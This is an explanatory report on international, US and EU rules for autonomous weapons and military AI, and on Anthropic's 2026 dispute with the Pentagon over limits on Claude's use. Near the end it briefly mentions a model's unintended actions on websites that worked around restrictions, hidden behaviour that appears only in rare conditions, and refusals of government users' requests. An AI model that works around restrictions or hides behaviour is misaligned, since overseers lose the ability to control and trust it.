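The US has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the three basic rules and reviews its weapons under its own directives. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates argue that existing rules already require human judgment where it matters most.

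### Thirteen years of talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add protocols to the treaty to cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2013 they called the first of three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons, and in 2016 set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

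The group started work in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons and that people cannot pass their responsibility to a machine. In 2023 the member states asked the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty.

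During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate a treaty based on an existing draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that campaigns on disarmament. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the chair of the group holding the talks, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the UN Secretary-General's target of a binding agreement by the end of 2026 would realistically be missed. In den Bosch later told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

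### What the experts agreed to call autonomous

The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

According to an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record, the chair told the closing session in September that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system can do. The experts had considered and rejected proposals based on what its designers meant it to do. The UN definition is stricter than the American approach, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon by intention. An Altius drone that could attack alone would seem to count as autonomous under it, even if the drone's crew had orders to approve every attack.

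The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which can take a system outside the definition. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. A system is still autonomous if they give it only a category and it determines which objects belong. Drones that hunt for scattered tanks by matching a model would therefore count as autonomous, as they probably do under the American directive.

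Definitions were contentious throughout the talks because they determine which weapons any later rules will cover. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, raised the concern that a narrow definition would leave many weapons unregulated. Austria warned that a poor definition adopted just to get consensus could damage the discussion for decades. The US replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

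The September consensus was also qualified. Turkey's delegate said his country would join it only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. Turkey took the word "must" in the report to restate duties that states already had. It did not accept that human control had to be constant or direct, or that anyone would have to share source code or training data. It also opposed using the report as a step towards a treaty. Turkey has a direct interest in these issues because its state-owned manufacturer STM is developing swarms whose operators do not approve each attack.

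### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what the experts would do next. In August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had jointly said the conference offered "the clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

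Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations on an AI weapons treaty and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw broad political support for controls in a UN vote on 29 October, when 163 countries backed a resolution.

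UN resolutions pass by majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, which in practice lets any member block a decision by objecting. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count midway through the conference. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the 98 included states that were only open to negotiating, so the headline slightly overstates support. A group that size would probably still have won a majority vote.

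Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the drafting closely. His account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) shows how the majority gave ground:

1. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the main parts were in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
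3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. That night the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about two in the morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions.
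6. By half past three, both had gone.

The adopted text calls for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The states will not decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the experts have finished.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The experts' task has moved from producing elements of an instrument to producing the instrument itself. But both the drafting and the later decision on legal force still require consensus, so the same states can block a treaty again in 2028.

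### What the main parties want

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. In March its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It objects that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission. A system that defends a base against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. American delegates also argue that a fixed standard would hold back countries that obeyed it while their adversaries ignored it. The United States still calls the expert group, where it can block proposals it opposes, "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons.

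Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

The states that want a protocol reply that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. They make a stronger case that the law is imprecise than that its principles are inadequate. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it doesn't limit how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover, and two governments can apply the same rule to the same munition and reach opposite conclusions. The American point about adversaries is still serious, because a government would struggle to verify a limit that another country could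 remove with a software update.

The Red Cross had asked for more than the experts agreed on. In June the ICRC (2026) urged states to launch negotiations on a new protocol at the conference. An August working paper from the ICRC (2026) proposed adding its two main demands to the draft: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

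Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue one outside the CCW. Countries that could not get a full ban on landmines through the CCW negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, and most of the world joined. The US, Russia and China did not, and several European countries have recently left because of the threat from Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could have much stronger rules than anything the CCW adopts, but it would probably begin without the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

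### The bills in Congress

In the United States, the more immediate question is whether Congress will turn Pentagon policy into law. That policy, Directive 3000.09, is an internal order, so the defence secretary can rewrite it without a congressional vote.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for 2027 on 10 June. As Arms Control Today describes it, the draft would make the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing senior reviews a matter of law. It would also give the standard more content. Systems would have to:

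- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- give the people in charge enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the more useful parts of the draft, because aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and the army had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft in tests before anyone died.

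The draft's effect depends largely on how officials read "supervise" and "intervene". If a person must be able to do both until the moment of impact, the draft would rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can override after launch. If planning the mission counts as supervision, the draft would change much less. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it is probably not meant to ban many of them.

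Testing is another weak point. The draft gives the Pentagon's operational test office the job of making sure that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee was much blunter about nuclear weapons, and would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. The ban does not cover using AI to choose targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. A president could therefore still decide to launch using a list of targets drawn up by software.

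Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes further than the committee's draft in several ways. It would restore a rule the Pentagon dropped in 2023, which barred uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets after losing their radio link, and extend it to autonomous weapons.

Schiff's bill also requires systems to show operators, in real or near real time, the quality and sufficiency of the data they rely on. If such a rule had applied to Maven, it might have had to flag old intelligence of the kind that Fecteau thinks led to the strike on the school in Minab.

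The bill would make one "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to it. This directly addresses the responsibility gap, but the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. Read literally, that could be a general responsible for hundreds of strikes a day, who could not exercise the "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" that the bill demands.

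The House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the Pentagon's policy to AI used in planning, which would cover some of the software that shapes an attack before any weapon is involved.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate committee's draft includes a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, but the Pentagon's internal memo of 30 November still allowed for Congress not passing the legislation needed to create one. Negotiators from the two chambers usually settle the final defence act around the end of the year, and they may drop or soften provisions that only one chamber wants. Schiff's bill went to the Armed Services Committee in June, but the committee based its text mainly on a different bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

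### Europe's rules for civilian AI

The European Union regulates human supervision of civilian AI in far more detail than any treaty regulates supervision of weapons. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps run a power grid. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, decide to ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The organisation using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary training and authority.

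When software identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. No equivalent rule specifies how people must check a machine-generated list of people to bomb.

The Act's labelling rules apply to works like the AI songs on Deezer. Companies that make AI generators must mark their output in a form that other software can detect. They are exempt if the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user put in, which is close to the distinction between assistive and acting systems. People who publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used. The text is exempt if a person, such as a newspaper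 editor, has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A synthetic band like the Velvet Sundown probably would not have to label its songs under the deepfake rule, because a deepfake has to resemble something that exists and an invented singer may not resemble any real person. The company behind the music generator would still have to mark the audio file.

These duties start at different times:

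| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Disclosing deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking the output of new generators | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking the output of generators already on sale by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight of most high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The oversight duty was due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone it, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Europe's most detailed rules on supervision are therefore not yet in force, and there is no evidence about how well they work.

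The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If a company sells the same software to a police force, the Act applies to that use. According to its preamble, the exclusion exists because national security is the responsibility of each member state and international law is the more suitable framework for weapons and other military AI. Under that framework, states have so far agreed on a mandate to develop an instrument whose legal force is still unknown.

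### Who regulates the list of targets?

The rules fit some systems much better than others:

| System | Law of armed conflict | UN experts' definition | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that searches for tanks | Binds the people who use it | Covered | Covered, with senior review | Excluded |
| Drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot chose | Binds the people who use it | Probably not covered | Covered, without senior review | Excluded |
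| Software that recommends targets | Binds the people who act on it | Not covered if a person approves each attack | Mostly not covered | Excluded |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Human oversight from December 2027 |

Software that recommends targets falls outside the UN definition because it does not engage them. If a headquarters connected such software directly to a missile launcher, the two might well count as a "functionally integrated combination" and become an autonomous weapon. Requiring a person to approve each strike would take the system outside the definition again, whether that person spent an hour on each target or 20 seconds. A government that wanted to avoid future rules on autonomous weapons would therefore have a reason to keep a human in the loop, but those rules would give it no reason to allow that person enough time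 to review each target.

Weapons reviews may not cover advisory software either. Article 36 applies to any new "means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether a program that only gives advice is one. A strong argument for reviewing such programs is that a system like Lavender can change how an army selects thousands of targets, which is a change of method in the ordinary sense. But each government decides for itself what to review.

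The US-led political declaration on military AI from 2023, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, expressly includes decision-support systems. It calls for measures such as training, testing and the ability to detect unintended behaviour, but it is not legally binding.

Schiff's bill comes closest to a binding rule, since it covers AI that helps to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage" targets. It also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select *or* engage targets without further human input, where the UN experts wrote "and". With "or", a system that only identified targets could qualify. However, both provisions apply only to a "weapon system", a term the bill's definitions leave open. The Pentagon could argue that Maven is a map and a set of databases, not a weapon system, so the House committee's approach of naming planning software seems more reliable.

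The Lieber Institute's article suggests minimum procedures for reviewing targets and stricter control for riskier functions. A minimum review time would be the simplest rule to write, but it may leave too little time to stop an incoming missile, and an officer could satisfy it by leaving a target on the screen without reviewing it. Records would probably help more. If the law required a system to log when a target appeared, which reports the officer opened and when they approved the strike, an investigator would need only an afternoon to check a claim like the one that Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each name. Both the Senate committee's draft and Schiff's bill require records of how a system selected its targets, but only Schiff's, as described, also requires a record of what the human operators did.

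## Can the company that supplies a model limit its military use?

A supplier can try to set limits that lawmakers have not. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on keeping two such limits in its terms for the Pentagon, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work. Two long rulings from the lawsuits that followed are among the best public evidence of what a supplier can control once the armed forces have its model.

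### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over such limits. The Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms allowed some uses that the commercial terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all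 lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But "human involvement" can mean very little. If it includes a commander's decision to launch, as Horowitz's reading of Directive 3000.09 suggests, then Parnell's statement doesn't rule out a munition that nobody can recall, which could still break Anthropic's terms. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would permit such a weapon, because no American law bans it.

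Claude's reported use in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made the argument worse. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Anthropic's questions about how the Pentagon was using Claude worried officials. In court, the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company had no objection to that use, and nothing in the court record shows that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it.

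### From ultimatum to ban

On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

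The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

In the meantime, the US had attacked Iran, and Claude was still running inside Maven. Talks had also continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say "we are very close here".

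### What OpenAI and the others accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes, but that it keeps red lines against mass domestic surveillance and against using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety systems it operates, and that its staff with security clearances would be involved.

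The weapons clause is weaker than the red line, because Pentagon policy does not require a person to control each attack, and the defence secretary can rewrite that policy. The restriction to the cloud may matter more in practice. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre, so the model couldn't steer the drone's final search, though it could still choose the targets before launch.

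Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his assessment was not neutral.

Less is known about Google and xAI. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, but that is only his account. In January he had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so any company that has signed a new one has presumably accepted the phrase. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with the government's treatment of Anthropic and filed a brief supporting the company in a personal capacity.

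### What a supplier controls on a classified network

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude in three ways: by training the model to refuse some requests, by running separate software that watches for harmful use and can step in, and by making customers agree to a usage policy. It can also stop supplying the model. These methods work much less well on a classified network:

| Method | What it can do there | What it cannot do |
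|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Give the supplier grounds to object or end the deal | Reveal a breach, because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts |
| Training | Make the model refuse some requests wherever it runs | Change after delivery, unless the customer installs a new model |
| Monitoring software | Record a risk score for each prompt | Block anything, or show Anthropic the scores |
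| Withdrawal of service | Deny the customer future models | Switch off a model already installed |

The district court found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The company can't alter a model or shut it down once it is installed. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

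Training is the only way to limit a model's use that stays with the model wherever it runs, but it works better for some bans than others. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse to help make a biological weapon because the request reveals the purpose. A request to say whether a picture shows a tank reveals much less. Claude is assisting if an analyst reads the answer, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if the answer goes straight to a launcher. The prompt could be identical in both cases, and only someone who could see the rest of the system would know the difference.

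Withdrawal takes effect slowly, because the Pentagon could keep using the model it has, which would fall behind newer ones over the following months. The prospect of falling behind gives a supplier some bargaining power with a customer that wants the best model, but no power over a particular strike.

### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August, district court judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

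The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Hegseth had used two different laws. The law before Lin defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Congress had aimed it at covert attacks and that a company arguing openly about contract terms was not an adversary. The law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that this broader law covered a supplier that builds restrictions into its model. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that even this law did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

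The courts disagreed about motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin noted that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The dates fit both accounts. Hegseth threatened Anthropic two days before that refusal, which favours the majority, though the press had been covering the dispute for weeks. Lin had stronger evidence in the Pentagon's memo, which justified the designation partly by the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

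In the case before Lin, the government also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and it stopped defending its claim that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

By early December 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude still stood under the broader law, but Lin had ruled the government-wide ban and the wider boycott unlawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one,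 but three cases are a small sample.

### The June memorandum

The president's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, deals with future suppliers. One clause seeks to stop a supplier from disabling or altering an AI system that the government relies on. Another orders the government to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of inconsistent conduct.

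The first clause would have changed little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic could not disable or alter an installed model. It matters more for a model that its maker runs in the cloud, because the maker could quickly change a safety filter. The clause might therefore have more effect on an arrangement like the one OpenAI described, in which the company runs the safety systems itself, than on Anthropic's.

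The second clause depends on what officials count as inconsistent. "Repeated pattern" suggests a single refusal would not be enough. But a company that turned down the same use in three successive negotiations might fall under the clause, even if it had told the Pentagon about its limits from the start and kept to its contract.

### The case for the company

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". A model's maker has watched it fail in thousands of tests and is well placed to know where it is unreliable. In his emails to Michael, Amodei presented the limits as based on this knowledge, not on doubts about how the Pentagon ran its operations.

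The unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic reported in October give the reliability argument some support, since a model that works around restrictions would be dangerous in charge of a weapon. But reliability depends on the model, and Amodei made the argument in February about systems Anthropic has since replaced. The company would therefore need to keep testing new models and be willing to drop the limit if they passed.

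Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date because AI can do things with Americans' data that legislators never considered. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would offer little protection against those uses.

Declining one kind of work also didn't give the company a veto over the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could use another supplier. The company repeatedly offered to help with the switch, and Lin's orders left the Pentagon free to make it.

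### The case for the government

That last argument is weaker if the customer can't leave quickly. Anthropic said Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model, and the government allowed six months to replace it. If a dispute about the meaning of a limit broke out during a war, troops could lose software they depend on, even if the limit had looked like an ordinary contract term in peacetime.

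According to Michael, for example, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic seems to have meant this as flexibility, but a commander facing an incoming missile could not wait for the company's answer.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. It adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The appeals court's majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks, according to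 *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon choose a different supplier, but a much weaker one for barring Anthropic from agencies that have nothing to do with war or for forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for payroll.

### Fact and authority

Anthropic and the government both rely on the fact that Claude's behaviour is hard to predict. Anthropic thinks this is why nobody should let Claude choose whom to kill. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and she and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that this unpredictability helped justify excluding it. However, the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any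 other such model, so the same concern would apply to any supplier that replaced Anthropic.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that tests could settle. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the incident that Lin's order describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testers could measure how often Claude Gov refuses legitimate military requests, and how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. They would find it much harder to rule out hidden behaviour that appears only in rare conditions in any supplier's model.

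Better tests would not settle whether the company or the military decides how a model is used. Even if Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that a model picked the wrong target once in every 200 attacks, Anthropic could refuse to supply it for that use, and the Pentagon could insist that commanders should make that judgment. One company's refusal also does not keep AI out of autonomous weapons if a competitor will take the contract.

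Congress could settle the question of authority. It already requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and, every year until 2029, the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April, Congress had passed no law on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be. If Congress banned the two uses that Anthropic refused, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them, whichever company signed it.
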